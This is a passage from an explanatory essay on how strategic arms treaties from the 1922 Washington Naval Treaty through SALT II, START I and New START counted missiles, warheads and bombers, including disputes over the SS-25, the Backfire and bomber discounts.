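A limit on total throw-weight would have avoided the argument over categories, because each missile would have counted according to how much it could lift. Defence Secretary Schlesinger considered throw-weight the main measure of strategic power and wanted to limit it directly. Kissinger at one point favoured a ceiling of 6.5 million pounds for each side but doubted that American negotiators could get it, since the Soviet Union would have had to make most of the cuts. START I eventually capped total throw-weight.

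Throw-weight was only a proxy for what worried the Pentagon, the ability to destroy Minuteman silos. That ability also depends on accuracy, which none of these definitions covered. Defence officials argued in 1972 that sufficiently accurate guidance would eventually make heavy warheads unnecessary. The SS-19 was as large as the critics said, but it was less dangerous to Minuteman in the 1970s than they feared, because Soviet missiles were less accurate than American analysts estimated. Analysts credited the first Soviet MIRVed missiles with landing half their warheads within about 470 metres of the target, and later within 400. The Soviet figure for the first SS-19 was 650 metres. Podvig calculates that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the silo-destroying capability that American intelligence had attributed to it a decade earlier.

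### Tons and cruisers in 1922

Naval negotiators had faced a similar problem with warships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy by tonnage, as a proxy for fighting power. A ship's weight changes as it loads and burns fuel, and navies stated it in different ways, so the treaty set a common measure called "standard displacement". This was the weight of a ship fully crewed and ready for sea, with its ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Unlike "heavy" in 1972, the term had an agreed meaning from the start. But because it excluded fuel, a navy could add fuel capacity, and therefore range, while using little of its tonnage allowance.

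The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to eight inches, but it did not limit their number or total tonnage. Most existing cruisers were considerably smaller. All five signatories soon built ships at or near the maximum, partly because each expected the others to do so. Some ships, including Japan's Myoko class, violated the treaty by exceeding 10,000 tons, but most of the competition was legal. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the total cruiser tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan, with a separate allowance for ships whose guns were larger than 6.1 inches.

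## Counting warheads by missile type: SALT II and START I

Classifying missiles as light or heavy did not tell either side how many warheads they carried. The SS-11 and the SS-19 were both light, but an SS-19 could strike six separate targets and an SS-11 only one. Ford and Brezhnev had agreed at Vladivostok to cap MIRVed launchers at 1,320, but neither government could look inside the other's silos to see which launchers held MIRVed missiles. The SALT II negotiators therefore relied on flight tests, which each side could observe.

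### One flight test decides for the whole type

The rule they wrote is a type rule, which counts every item of a type as having a feature once one item of that type has shown it. It works in four steps, which the articles and agreed statements in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *SALT II Text* (1979) set out:

1. A missile type counts as MIRVed once a missile of that type has flown with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, even if others of the type have flown with only one.
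2. A launcher that holds or fires a missile of a MIRVed type counts as a MIRVed launcher.
3. Every launcher of the same type then counts as MIRVed too, whatever is inside it.
4. All of these launchers count towards the ceilings on MIRVed launchers, except those that the owner uses only for testing and training.

The Soviet Union had flight-tested the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 both with MIRVs and with a single warhead. It could deploy any of them with one warhead, but the silo would still count as MIRVed.

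The idea came from the Vladivostok accord. *Vladivostok and Beyond* (Firmage and Henry, 1975), a law review article, described the rule as counting the entire category of any missile tested with multiple warheads. The Soviet delegation in Geneva accepted the American version only in the autumn of 1976, with an exception for two missile fields.

The rule depends on each side's ability to recognise a MIRV test. A MIRVed missile carries its re-entry vehicles on a small powered platform called a bus, which turns and changes speed before releasing each one. In a 1979 paper for a mock Senate hearing on SALT II, Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University described the American equipment for observing such tests. Radars and infrared sensors on ships near the impact area could detect the separate re-entry vehicles and estimate their weight. Analysts could count the vehicles by radar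 or infer the number from the movements of the bus. Satellites also intercepted telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its engineers during a test.

Milburn and Watman argued that a secret weapons programme would have to escape notice in development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50 per cent chance of catching each stage, the chance of missing all four would be about 6 per cent. That figure is probably too low because it assumes the stages are independent, and a government that could hide its tests would probably be good at hiding its factories too. The United States had also just lost its radar stations in Iran, but a long-range missile test is hard to hide because the missile crosses thousands of kilometres of open sky.

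A flight test shows what a type of missile can carry, but the missile in a particular silo may carry less. The rule counts every launcher as if its missile carried the type's full load, so almost all of its errors are overcounts. It would undercount only if a state put MIRVs on a type of missile it had flight-tested with just a single warhead.

In September 1977, President Jimmy Carter told Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, that a state could test a new missile and then install on it MIRVs that it had already tested on another, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Gromyko replied by asking since when the United States had been "a technically underdeveloped country". But Carter's point did not depend on the quality of American sensors, because even a perfect radar would have recorded only a single-warhead test.

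The treaty closed part of this gap with a rule on weight. If a missile type had flown by 1 May 1979 and carried a single re-entry vehicle with a device for aiming it, the re-entry vehicle had to weigh at least half the throw-weight. A missile that can throw 1,000 kg but flies with a single 200 kg re-entry vehicle has room for several more. If the re-entry vehicle weighs 500 kg, the missile cannot carry a second one of that size, because the aiming device takes up part of the remaining 500 kg.

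### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The two exceptional fields were at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Soviet Ukraine. According to the 1976 *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* to Kissinger, they had 180 launchers, all of the type that American analysts associated with the SS-19. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-19s and others SS-11s, but there was "no hard evidence on the mix". The Soviet delegation offered to count all SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launchers outside these fields as MIRVed. It wanted to treat the two fields separately because, it said, more of their silos held missiles without MIRVs than with them.

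If that was true, at least 91 of the 180 launchers were not MIRVed. An older CIA estimate, published by the document archive The Black Vault, is consistent with the Soviet claim. It put 120 SS-11 launchers at the two fields in October 1972, possibly for use against Europe. If those 120 kept their SS-11s and only the later 60 received SS-19s, two-thirds of the silos would have held missiles without MIRVs. This is an inference from the totals, and American intelligence could not confirm it.

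Carter insisted on counting all 180. Gromyko called the issue "artificially contrived" and said American satellites could tell the two kinds of launcher apart by visible features. The American claim that they could not seems sincere, because Iklé had also made it in a secret memo to his own government, where he had nothing to gain by bluffing. Gromyko still gave way, telling Carter the decision had been "quite painful". In return, he relied on Carter's assurance that the United States would not limit how many heavy missiles could have MIRVs.

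The treaty names both fields and counts all their launchers toward the MIRV ceilings. This concession used up at least 91 of the 820 MIRVed ICBM launchers the Soviet Union was allowed, or about 11 per cent, on missiles that had no MIRVs.

The Soviet Union would have lost less from the overcounting if it had replaced the SS-11s in those silos with SS-19s, since the silos already counted as MIRVed. Overcounting gives a state a reason to build up to the number already counted against it. It also discourages a state from creating lookalikes, and the treaty added a rule to prevent new ones. If a party built or substantially altered a launcher after the treaty took effect, it had to be clear from the outside whether the launcher was for MIRVed missiles. The rule exempted construction already under way when the treaty was signed.

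### A missile banned for its resemblance to another

The SS-16 posed a similar problem over range. It was a light, three-stage ICBM with one warhead, designed to be fired from a vehicle. The SS-20, a missile for targets in Europe and Asia, used the SS-16's first two stages and also travelled on a vehicle. SALT II did not limit the SS-20 because its range was below 5,500 km. American officials worried that the Soviet Union could build up SS-20s, as the treaty allowed, and then turn them into ICBMs by adding a third stage.

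The treaty banned the SS-16 altogether because counting its launchers would not have removed this worry. The Soviet Union promised not to produce, test or deploy the missile, or to make its third stage, its re-entry vehicle or the device for aiming that vehicle. These are the parts that would distinguish an SS-16 from an SS-20. The two governments attached the ban to a paragraph that barred both sides from converting launchers of shorter-range missiles into ICBM launchers, or testing them for that purpose.

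The Soviet Union gave up little by accepting the ban, because it had only just begun to build the SS-16 and valued the SS-20 more. The dispute over Derazhnya and Pervomaysk was harder to settle because the silos there already held missiles that the Soviet Union wanted to keep.

### Ceilings inside ceilings

SALT II set four main ceilings, each inside the one above it. Both sides could choose their own mix within them.

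| What counts | Ceiling | United States, November 1978 | Soviet Union, November 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All missile launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles | 2,400, falling to 2,250 | 2,284 | 2,504 |
| MIRVed missiles and launchers, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,046 | 704 |
| MIRVed missiles and launchers only | 1,200 | 1,046 | 704 |
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 576 |

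The 1,200 figure was an American proposal. Gromyko offered 1,250, but Carter wanted this ceiling to be 120 below the next one. The United States could fill that gap with bombers carrying cruise missiles, which Carter considered a fair balance for the Soviet lead in heavy missiles. The Soviet Union could have up to 308 heavy missiles. The treaty does not state this limit, but its ban on new silos and on converting light ones had the same effect, and Gromyko confirmed the number to Carter.

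In November 1977, Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, explained the lowest ceiling, on MIRVed ICBMs, to senators (testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations*, 1978). The administration considered Soviet MIRVed ICBMs the forces most dangerous to stability. Vance thought limiting all of them was at least as useful as limiting only the largest missiles. He admitted that the treaty would probably not stop the Soviet Union from eventually being able to destroy the Minuteman silos, because its engineers could improve accuracy and the ceiling would allow enough warheads.

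Both sides were below all three of the lower ceilings. According to data reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union had increased its MIRVed ICBM launchers from 576 to 608 by June 1979, and the treaty allowed 212 more.

### Freezing the number of warheads

A ceiling on MIRVed launchers still allows a state to put more warheads on each missile. Firmage and Henry had pointed out that under the Vladivostok terms a MIRVed missile could carry any number of warheads. SALT II limited each existing type of ICBM to the largest number of re-entry vehicles it had flown with by 1 May 1979. The maximum was four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18.

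A state could also have prepared for a larger load while obeying the limit, by having a bus rehearse the manoeuvres for twelve re-entry vehicles and release only ten. The treaty therefore counted each aiming-and-release manoeuvre in a test, whether or not the bus released anything, and capped the number at the type's maximum. It also banned re-entry vehicles lighter than the lightest already flown on that type of MIRVed missile, because lighter ones would have let the same missile carry more.

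The highest number tested was sometimes far above the number deployed. The United States had flown the Minuteman III with seven re-entry vehicles but had never deployed it with more than three. A freeze at seven would have allowed the United States to more than double the number on each deployed missile, so it promised in the treaty not to test or deploy the missile with more than three. Soviet satellites could not have counted the re-entry vehicles on missiles in their silos, however.

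Submarine missiles had a looser limit. Neither side could flight-test one with more than 14 re-entry vehicles, the number on the American Poseidon. By 1979 the Trident I had been tested with seven, half the number the treaty allowed.

The launcher ceiling and the warhead freeze together put an upper bound on warheads that nobody could count directly. If the Soviet Union had filled its 820 places with 308 SS-18s and 512 SS-19s, it could have had:

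- 308 × 10 = 3,080 warheads on SS-18s
- 512 × 6 = 3,072 warheads on SS-19s
- 6,152 warheads in all

According to the data annexed to START I, the Soviet Union had 744 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs in September 1990, with 5,958 attributed warheads out of 6,612 for all its ICBMs. Firmage and Henry had warned in 1975 that the Vladivostok terms would let the Soviet Union reach 6,700 or more land-based warheads by 1985. SALT II's extra rules therefore did not prevent a force of roughly the size that had alarmed them. But the rules made the force's maximum size predictable and limited the SS-18, which had the throw-weight for many more small warheads, to ten warheads.

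### One new type, and five per cent

SALT II allowed each side only one new type of ICBM, because freezing the warheads on existing missiles would have achieved little if each side could freely design new missiles. The new type had to be light and could carry up to ten warheads. The five per cent test described earlier determined whether a missile counted as new. Missiles were always compared with those that had flown by 1 May 1979, so a designer could not enlarge a missile by five per cent, treat the result as the new baseline and enlarge it again.

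The permitted new missile needed its own baseline, because designs change during development. The treaty used the missile's dimensions and weights at its 25th launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. After that, they could vary from the baseline by no more than five per cent.

The limit on changes in throw-weight was meant to stop improvements, but removing re-entry vehicles from a missile could reduce its throw-weight by much more than five per cent. Without an exception, a state that cut its force this way would have created a forbidden new type. The negotiators therefore allowed any decrease that came from carrying fewer re-entry vehicles or decoys, and less propellant to match.

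SALT II allowed each side one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile, whether it carried one warhead or ten. Both sides chose missiles with ten, the American Peacekeeper and the Soviet SS-24. Many strategists considered a small, mobile missile with one warhead safer for both sides, since it was hard to find and destroying it would eliminate only one warhead. But the rule did not allow either side to add such a missile as a second new type.

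### The SS-25

In February 1983 the Soviet Union began test flights of the SS-25, a road-mobile, solid-fuelled missile with one warhead. Moscow had already declared the SS-24 as its one new type. The Soviet government said that the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13, a three-stage solid-fuelled missile from the 1960s. The Soviet names for the two missiles, RS-12 for the SS-13 and RS-12M for the SS-25, reflected this claim.

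President Ronald Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the SS-25 was a "probable violation" and a year later dropped the word "probable". His administration argued that the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by more than five per cent, which made it a second new type. It added that even if the SS-25 was an old type, as Moscow claimed, it broke the treaty because, based on one test, its re-entry vehicle weighed less than half its throw-weight. The half-weight rule applied to types that had flown by May 1979, so Moscow's own claim placed the SS-25 under it.

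The Soviet government replied that the Americans had miscalculated the SS-13's throw-weight by leaving out guidance and other equipment that they did count on the newer missile. SALT II gave this argument some support, because its definition of throw-weight included "other appropriate devices" for aiming a re-entry vehicle, and engineers could disagree about which equipment on a 1960s missile qualified.

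The Soviet Union's own declared data for START I favour the American side. They list a throw-weight of 600 kg for the SS-13 and 1,000 kg for the SS-25, a difference of 67 per cent. For the SS-25 to pass the five per cent test, the SS-13's throw-weight would have had to be at least 952 kg, so the missing equipment would have had to weigh about 350 kg. START defined throw-weight somewhat differently, so this does not completely settle the matter, but the Soviet explanation still has to account for a large difference.

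SALT II's drafters could have prevented much of the argument by having each side declare the length, diameter and weights of its existing missiles. The data agreed in 1979 give only the numbers of launchers and bombers, so each side had to estimate the baseline figures for the other's missiles from old flight tests. The SS-13 was tested when American sensors were poorer.

Encryption made the estimates harder. Milburn and Watman noted that analysts could calculate throw-weight from the fuel-flow data in a missile's telemetry. SALT II allowed a state to encrypt telemetry unless doing so impeded verification. The United States accused the Soviet Union of encrypting more than the treaty allowed, and the Soviets asked which measurements the Americans needed. The United States would not answer, because a list would have shown what its intelligence services could intercept. Without that list, it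 was difficult to establish which encryption impeded verification and so to enforce the ban.

Neither government was legally bound by the rule. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, the United States never ratified SALT II, but Carter and then Reagan agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did. In May 1986 Reagan announced that he would no longer be guided by its limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists the SS-25, encryption and an excess of Soviet delivery vehicles among his reasons. Even if the Senate had approved the treaty, it would already have expired on 31 December 1985.

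The United States also had a reason to want the rule gone. In 1983 a presidential commission recommended a small missile with one warhead, later called Midgetman. The United States could not have flown Midgetman under SALT II either, because it had used its allowance on the Peacekeeper.

### Fixed numbers in START I

START I replaced SALT II's yes-or-no rule on MIRVs with attribution, which assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Three types show how these numbers related to flight tests.

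| Missile | Most re-entry vehicles flown by May 1979 | Warheads attributed in START I |
|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | 10 | 10 |
| Minuteman III | 7 | 3 |
| Trident I | 7 | 8 |

START I's number for the SS-18 matches the number the SALT II method would have given. Its number for the Trident I is higher than the missile's 1979 maximum, an increase SALT II would have allowed under its looser limit on submarine missiles. Its number for the Minuteman III is based on the warheads the missile actually carried, even though it had been tested with seven.

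Multiplying each type's number by its deployed missiles gives the American total for September 1990:

| Missile | Deployed | Warheads attributed to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II | 450 | 1 | 450 |
| Minuteman III | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Peacekeeper | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Poseidon | 192 | 10 | 1,920 |
| Trident I | 384 | 8 | 3,072 |
| Trident II | 96 | 8 | 768 |
| All missiles | 1,672 | | 8,210 |

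START allowed 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, within the overall limit of 6,000, so the United States had to remove 3,310 from this total. Retiring one Peacekeeper and its silo reduced the count by ten, and retiring a Minuteman II reduced it by one. SALT II would have counted each as a single launcher. Attributing warheads to each missile type therefore gave both governments a reason to cut their most heavily loaded missiles first, without anyone having to see a warhead.

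START attributed fewer warheads to some missile types than they had flown with, which created a new risk that a side would deploy more warheads than were counted. The United States, for example, knew how to put seven on a Minuteman III. START therefore barred each side from flying or deploying a missile with more re-entry vehicles than its attributed number. Satellites could not check how many a deployed missile carried, so each side could also make up to ten inspections a year to confirm that a missile of its choice carried no more than the number allowed. SALT II could do without inspectors largely because it counted warheads by how each missile type had been flight-tested.

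For new types, START went back to counting the highest number of re-entry vehicles flown, but in most cases it set a minimum to counter the trick that Carter had described. The minimum was the number of re-entry vehicles that would fit within 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight, rounded down. For example, if a new missile had a throw-weight of 4,000 kg and the lightest re-entry vehicle it had flown weighed 300 kg, 40 per cent of the throw-weight would be 1,600 kg, enough for 5.3 re-entry vehicles. The missile would therefore count as at least five warheads, even if it had never flown with more than two.

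The treaty also dealt with the gap the SS-25 had exposed. Each side declared the dimensions and weights of all its missile types, and the data listed the SS-13 and SS-25 as separate types with one warhead each.

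## Counting weapons on bombers

START I inspectors could check the re-entry vehicles on a missile, but they would normally find no weapons to count inside a bomber. According to the Arms Control Association, neither country usually keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers. The bombs and cruise missiles (small, winged, pilotless aircraft that fly to their targets) stay in storage until a crew loads them.

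Loads also change from one mission to the next. The nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen wrote in 2010 that American and Russian bombers could carry a maximum of 6 to 20 weapons each, depending on the aircraft. Flight tests establish the number for a missile but not for a bomber, which can fly for years without carrying a nuclear weapon. Bombers may also drop conventional bombs, so a base full of them may have no nuclear task.

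The 1972 agreement did not limit bombers. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker 1980), a study by an American air force colonel at a State Department seminar, traces the omission to 1968. Moscow wanted to keep its air defences off the agenda, and limits on bombers would have raised the subject. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff saw little point in limiting bombers when both fleets were already shrinking, and Washington admitted that it was hard to distinguish strategic aircraft from tactical ones.

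### One aircraft under five treaties

Later negotiators did count bombers, with very different results. The table shows how one American B-52 equipped for 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles would have counted under their rules, and how a bomber carrying only bombs or short-range missiles would have counted.

| Treaty | B-52 with 20 long-range cruise missiles | Bomber with other nuclear weapons |
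|---|---|---|
| SALT II, 1979 | No warhead count, but one place under the 1,320 ceiling on MIRVed systems | No warhead count |
| START I, 1991 | 10 warheads, or 20 for each such bomber beyond the first 150 | 1 warhead |
| START II, 1993, never in force | 20 warheads | The number of weapons it was equipped to carry |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | American method: the weapons stored at its base. Russian method: none | The same |
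| New START, 2010 | 1 warhead | 1 warhead |

SALT II, START I and New START also counted each aircraft once towards a limit on delivery vehicles.

Early in 1976, *Note From President Ford to the Soviet Leadership* proposed the method that SALT II later used, counting each bomber with cruise missiles of more than 600 km range as a MIRVed launcher. This rule favored bombers. SALT II limited existing bomber types to 20 such missiles each, so the 120 places Carter had reserved for them could hold 2,400 warheads, while 120 SS-18 silos would have held 1,200.

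A second limit, on the whole fleet, capped the number of long-range cruise missiles at 28 times the number of bombers equipped for them, according to the text published by the American Presidency Project. Since existing types could carry only 20 each, this left room for a larger future carrier. For example, a force of 60 B-52s with 20 missiles each and 60 new aircraft with 36 each would have averaged 28.

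START I (the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) counted an American cruise-missile bomber as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight. Each number was half the maximum load the treaty allowed, which was 20 for American bombers and 16 for Soviet ones. This rule covered the first 150 American bombers and the first 180 Soviet ones, so 150 American bombers could carry 3,000 cruise missiles and count as 1,500 warheads. Each additional bomber counted at the largest load for which its variant was equipped.

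*START II* ended the discount by counting each bomber at the number of nuclear weapons it was actually equipped to carry.

### Telling one bomber from another

When one version of an aircraft counts for more than another, each side must be able to tell the versions apart. Under the SALT II agreed statements, reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, if one bomber of a type was equipped for long-range cruise missiles, every bomber of that type counted as equipped for them unless it had "functionally related observable differences". These were features, visible to satellites, that showed the aircraft could not perform the mission in question. The Soviet Union had to add such features to the 31 tankers described earlier.

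The negotiators accepted a weaker test for the B-52 and the other heavy bombers already in service. Any external difference was enough, even one that did not affect what the aircraft could carry. A country could fit a distinctive fairing to its cruise-missile carriers and leave its other bombers unchanged. The other side could then count the marked aircraft by satellite, but the lack of a fairing would not prove that a bomber could not carry the missiles.

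The United States needed an exception like this. In June 1979 it declared 573 heavy bombers, of which three were equipped for long-range cruise missiles. If those three had caused the whole fleet to count toward the 1,320 ceiling, the U.S. total would have been about 1,600.

The negotiators also made an exception for the Tupolev-142, a Soviet anti-submarine aircraft closely related to the Tupolev-95 bomber. They declared it a different type that needed no observable differences, and added that this set no precedent.

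Cruise missiles created a further problem. The foreword to Huisken's monograph on their role in SALT II explains that an observer cannot reliably tell a cruise missile's range or warhead type by examining it, watching its tests or noting what carries it. In November 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, asked whether Soviet bombers could escape the limits if Moscow called their cruise missiles conventional. According to Croker, Carter then dropped his opposition to restricting conventional cruise missiles. SALT II therefore applied to any armed cruise missile with a range above 600 km. It also barred both sides from testing such missiles from aircraft other than bombers, except for up to 16 test aircraft, which ruled out the cheap option of loading them onto cargo planes.

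START I exempted conventional missiles, but only types first tested from a heavy bomber after 1988 and distinguishable from nuclear ones. The treaty also relied on where aircraft were based. The State Department's *Definitions Annex* sorts heavy bombers into five categories by armament or purpose. Bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, bombers with other nuclear weapons and conventional bombers had to use separate bases. The cruise missiles could not be kept at the other categories' bases, and their storage areas had to be at least 100 km from those bases. An inspector who found one cruise missile at the wrong base would have found a violation, without needing to know the total number of missiles. A bomber converted to a conventional role could not return to a nuclear one.

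### Was the Backfire a heavy bomber?

All these rules applied only to heavy bombers, which SALT II defined mainly by listing them: the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. A future type would count if it could carry out a heavy bomber's mission "in a manner similar or superior to" that of the listed types. The definition gave no figure for range or weight, and the Standing Consultative Commission had yet to agree on criteria for judging future types.

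The Soviet Tupolev-22M, a supersonic bomber with movable wings that NATO called the Backfire, was hard to classify. In January 1976 the Soviet side guaranteed that its maximum operational radius, the distance it could fly out and still return, was 2,200 to 2,400 km. Published Western estimates that Croker cites put the radius above 4,600 km.

These figures may assume different flight profiles. A bomber can fly much farther at high altitude and subsonic speed than at low altitude or supersonic speed. In *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger*, Kissinger reported that he had asked which profile the Soviet figure assumed, and that a Soviet general merely repeated the official guarantee.

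The Central Intelligence Agency's estimate of the Backfire's range was well below the Defense Intelligence Agency's, but both accepted that the aircraft had at least a marginal ability to reach the United States without refuelling, on a one-way flight at high altitude that ended in a third country. Both also accepted that its main job was to attack Europe and ships at sea. The Soviet Union divided its Backfires almost equally between long-range aviation and the navy.

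The dispute was therefore about whether to count an aircraft by what it could do or by what its owner meant it to do. The Joint Chiefs wanted the Backfire counted because of its range. SALT II generally counted missiles by what they could do, so the Joint Chiefs' position was the consistent one. The treaty's definition of a heavy bomber also gave them some support, because it listed the Myasishchev, which *Reckless Concession* (1976), an article kept in CIA files, describes as less capable than the Backfire.

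Applying the same principle to both sides would have hurt the United States, however. Soviet negotiators had argued since 1969 that any weapon able to hit the other side's homeland was strategic, including American aircraft based in Europe and Asia, and Washington had worked to keep those aircraft out of the total. The SALT task force in the Defence Secretary's office considered the Backfire "the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber". Officials in the office told Croker they favoured counting it only if Moscow agreed without reopening the question of the American aircraft, and they saw no prospect of that.

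Counting the Backfire would also have forced the Soviet Union, which was already above the ceiling, to scrap a missile or another bomber for every Backfire it kept. To reduce these cuts, Kissinger offered in January 1976 to exempt the 120 Backfires already built and count only later ones. When Brezhnev refused, Kissinger proposed a limit of 275 until 1982, outside the main total, but that also failed. Brezhnev had given Ford his word that the aircraft was no threat to the United States, and he treated further demands as an insult.

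The two governments settled the Backfire question outside the treaty. At the Vienna summit in June 1979, Brezhnev read a statement saying that the Soviet Union would not give the bomber intercontinental capability or raise production above "the present rate". The statement gave no figure for that rate, just as the 1972 silo rule gave none for "present dimensions". Carter asked Gromyko to confirm that the rate was 30 a year, and Gromyko refused to answer. Brezhnev confirmed it the next day after an angry exchange.

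A cap of 30 a year would have allowed about 195 more Backfires before SALT II expired at the end of 1985. The cap did not settle which improvements to the aircraft were allowed. That August, the White House told senators that Carter had said a significant increase in range or payload would be inconsistent with the Soviet assurances. Moscow replied that unilateral interpretations did not bind it, the same position each side had taken in 1972 when it disliked a statement by the other.

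The exemption was easier to justify as a bargain than under the definition. The Backfire added little to what thousands of Soviet missile warheads could already do, and the Carter administration cared more about protecting its cruise missiles and its aircraft in Europe. Carter also reserved the right to build a comparable bomber. START I again left the Backfire off its list of heavy bombers.

### One bomber, one warhead

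In 2010 American negotiators wanted New START to count the weapons stored at bomber bases. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010), Russia refused, perhaps because it didn't want inspectors there or because it had never counted stored bomber weapons under the Moscow Treaty. The two sides agreed to count each bomber as one weapon, an arbitrary number. Inspectors could still check the aircraft, and Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that each heavy bomber would have a unique identification number.

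In *The “New START” Agreement* (2010), Christopher Ford worked out what this meant for the United States, which had 60 nuclear-capable bombers (44 B-52s and 16 B-2s).

- 44 B-52s × 20 weapons = 880
- 16 B-2s × 16 weapons = 256
- 60 bombers, 1,136 weapons

Sixteen weapons on every aircraft would make 960, and 20 on every aircraft would make 1,200. New START counted 60.

The number of warheads counted per bomber also affected missiles, because New START had a single limit of 1,550 for all warheads. Any part of that limit that bombers did not use was available for missile warheads. Kristensen asked why the negotiators had not chosen ten, as in START I, or twelve, his estimate of a medium load.

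| Warheads counted for each bomber | Total for 60 bombers | Places left for missile warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the treaty's rule | 60 | 1,490 |
| 10 | 600 | 950 |
| 12 | 720 | 830 |
| 20 for a B-52, 16 for a B-2 | 1,136 | 414 |

This comparison assumes a limit of 1,550, but the negotiators would probably have set a higher limit if the bomber rule had been stricter. The United States had 336 submarine missiles, most of which carried several warheads, and would hardly have accepted a limit that left room for only 414 missile warheads.

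The objection that the rule exaggerated the cuts is harder to answer. Kristensen estimated that the United States had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads and Russia about 2,600, including weapons at bomber bases. Under the new rule, the same forces counted as about 1,650 and 1,740. The rule alone lowered the American total by a fifth and the Russian total by a third, before either country had removed any weapons. The White House announced a cut of 30 per cent by comparing the new limit of 1,550 with the Moscow Treaty's upper limit of 2,200, but the American total under the older treaty had included weapons stored at bomber bases.

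Christopher Ford calculated that with full bombers and one warhead on every missile, the United States could have deployed 1,922 warheads under New START, more than the Moscow Treaty's lower figure of 1,700. His total is a theoretical maximum, since no bombers were then on standby with nuclear weapons aboard. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that if "deployed" means loaded on an aircraft, counting one warhead per bomber overstated the number.

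The United States had moved many bombs and cruise missiles from its bomber bases to central storage so that they would not count under the Moscow Treaty. New START counted only the aircraft, which, as Kristensen noted, removed that incentive.

Defenders of the discount argue that bombers are the least suitable weapons for a surprise attack. They take hours to reach their targets and can be recalled on the way, unlike ballistic missiles. The treaties also left air defences unrestricted, while the ABM Treaty limited defences against missiles until the United States withdrew in 2002. Long-range cruise missiles weaken this last point because bombers can release them hundreds of kilometres away, beyond many of the defences. START I reflected this difference by counting each bomber equipped with such missiles as eight or ten warheads and every other bomber as one, but New START counted both kinds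 the same way.

The critics were not especially alarmed. Kristensen wanted both countries to ratify the treaty, and Ford wrote that it would not be a disaster if each side loaded up its bombers. They mainly objected to the claimed size of the reductions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said any advantage from the rule would go to the United States, which it said had more nuclear-capable bombers. The critics' figures don't support that. Kristensen thought the rule left out 860 Russian warheads and 450 American ones, and Ford listed 79 Russian heavy bombers in 2008, compared with the 60 American ones.

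New START's negotiators could have kept the bomber discount from creating extra room for missiles by setting a separate limit on missile warheads, as START I did. START I allowed at most 4,900 missile warheads within its overall limit of 6,000, so at least 1,100 places were available only to bombers. Kristensen expected Russia to leave much of the extra room unused because its missile force was ageing. The United States, however, had missiles with empty warhead spaces and stored warheads to fill them.

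## Dealing with warheads removed from missiles

A state can reduce its deployed warheads by taking some off its missiles and keeping the missiles, which negotiators call downloading. The missiles can still carry their old load, so the state can later put warheads back. The number it could put back is its upload potential.

A Minuteman III in its silo today carries one warhead, which is the number New START counted, but it has a capacity of three. The United States also keeps a reserve of spare warheads in storage. A state's upload potential, the number of warheads it could add to its missiles, can't exceed the number of empty places or the number of stored warheads that fit them, whichever is smaller. A state with 100 missiles, two empty places on each and 150 stored warheads that fit could add 150 warheads.

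American officials call the reserve a hedge against a fault in one type of warhead or worsening relations with another nuclear power. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the American military has about 3,700 warheads, with about 1,770 deployed and about 1,930 in storage. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, by the same team, estimates that Russia has about 1,796 deployed long-range warheads and about 810 stored ones.

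### START I: limited credit for downloading

Because START I attributed a fixed number of warheads to each missile, downloading gained a state nothing unless the treaty lowered that number. Article III allowed this for existing types, under several restrictions:

- The reductions could total no more than 1,250 warheads on each side at any one time.
- The United States could reduce the number for the Minuteman III and two other types. The Soviet Union could do so for two types besides the SS-N-18, a submarine missile that it had flown with seven warheads and that the treaty counted as three.
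- Reductions on those other types could total no more than 500 warheads, and no missile's number could fall by more than four.
- If a Minuteman III's number fell at all, or another missile's fell by more than two, the owner had to destroy the platform that held its re-entry vehicles and fit a new one.
- A side could not base missiles of one type but with different attributed numbers at the same ICBM base.

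The Soviet Union used most of its allowance immediately. It had 224 SS-N-18s with four uncounted warheads each, a total of 896, which left 354 for other missiles. Cutting all 500 Minuteman IIIs from three warheads to one would have used 1,000 of the American allowance and left 250.

The cap allowed both sides to download missiles while limiting how many warheads could leave the count and later return. At 1,250, it was about a fifth of the treaty's overall limit of 6,000. The platform rule slowed any return, because a state would have had to build and install platforms with places for the extra warheads before it could put them back on missiles. The rule on bases helped inspectors, who could expect the same number of warheads on every missile of a type at a given base.

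### START II: no land-based MIRVs

START II would have eliminated all land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Good Authority's *As New START expires, what's next* explains that a government that expected to lose such missiles in a first strike might feel pressure to use them early in a crisis. The treaty would still have allowed submarine missiles to carry several warheads each.

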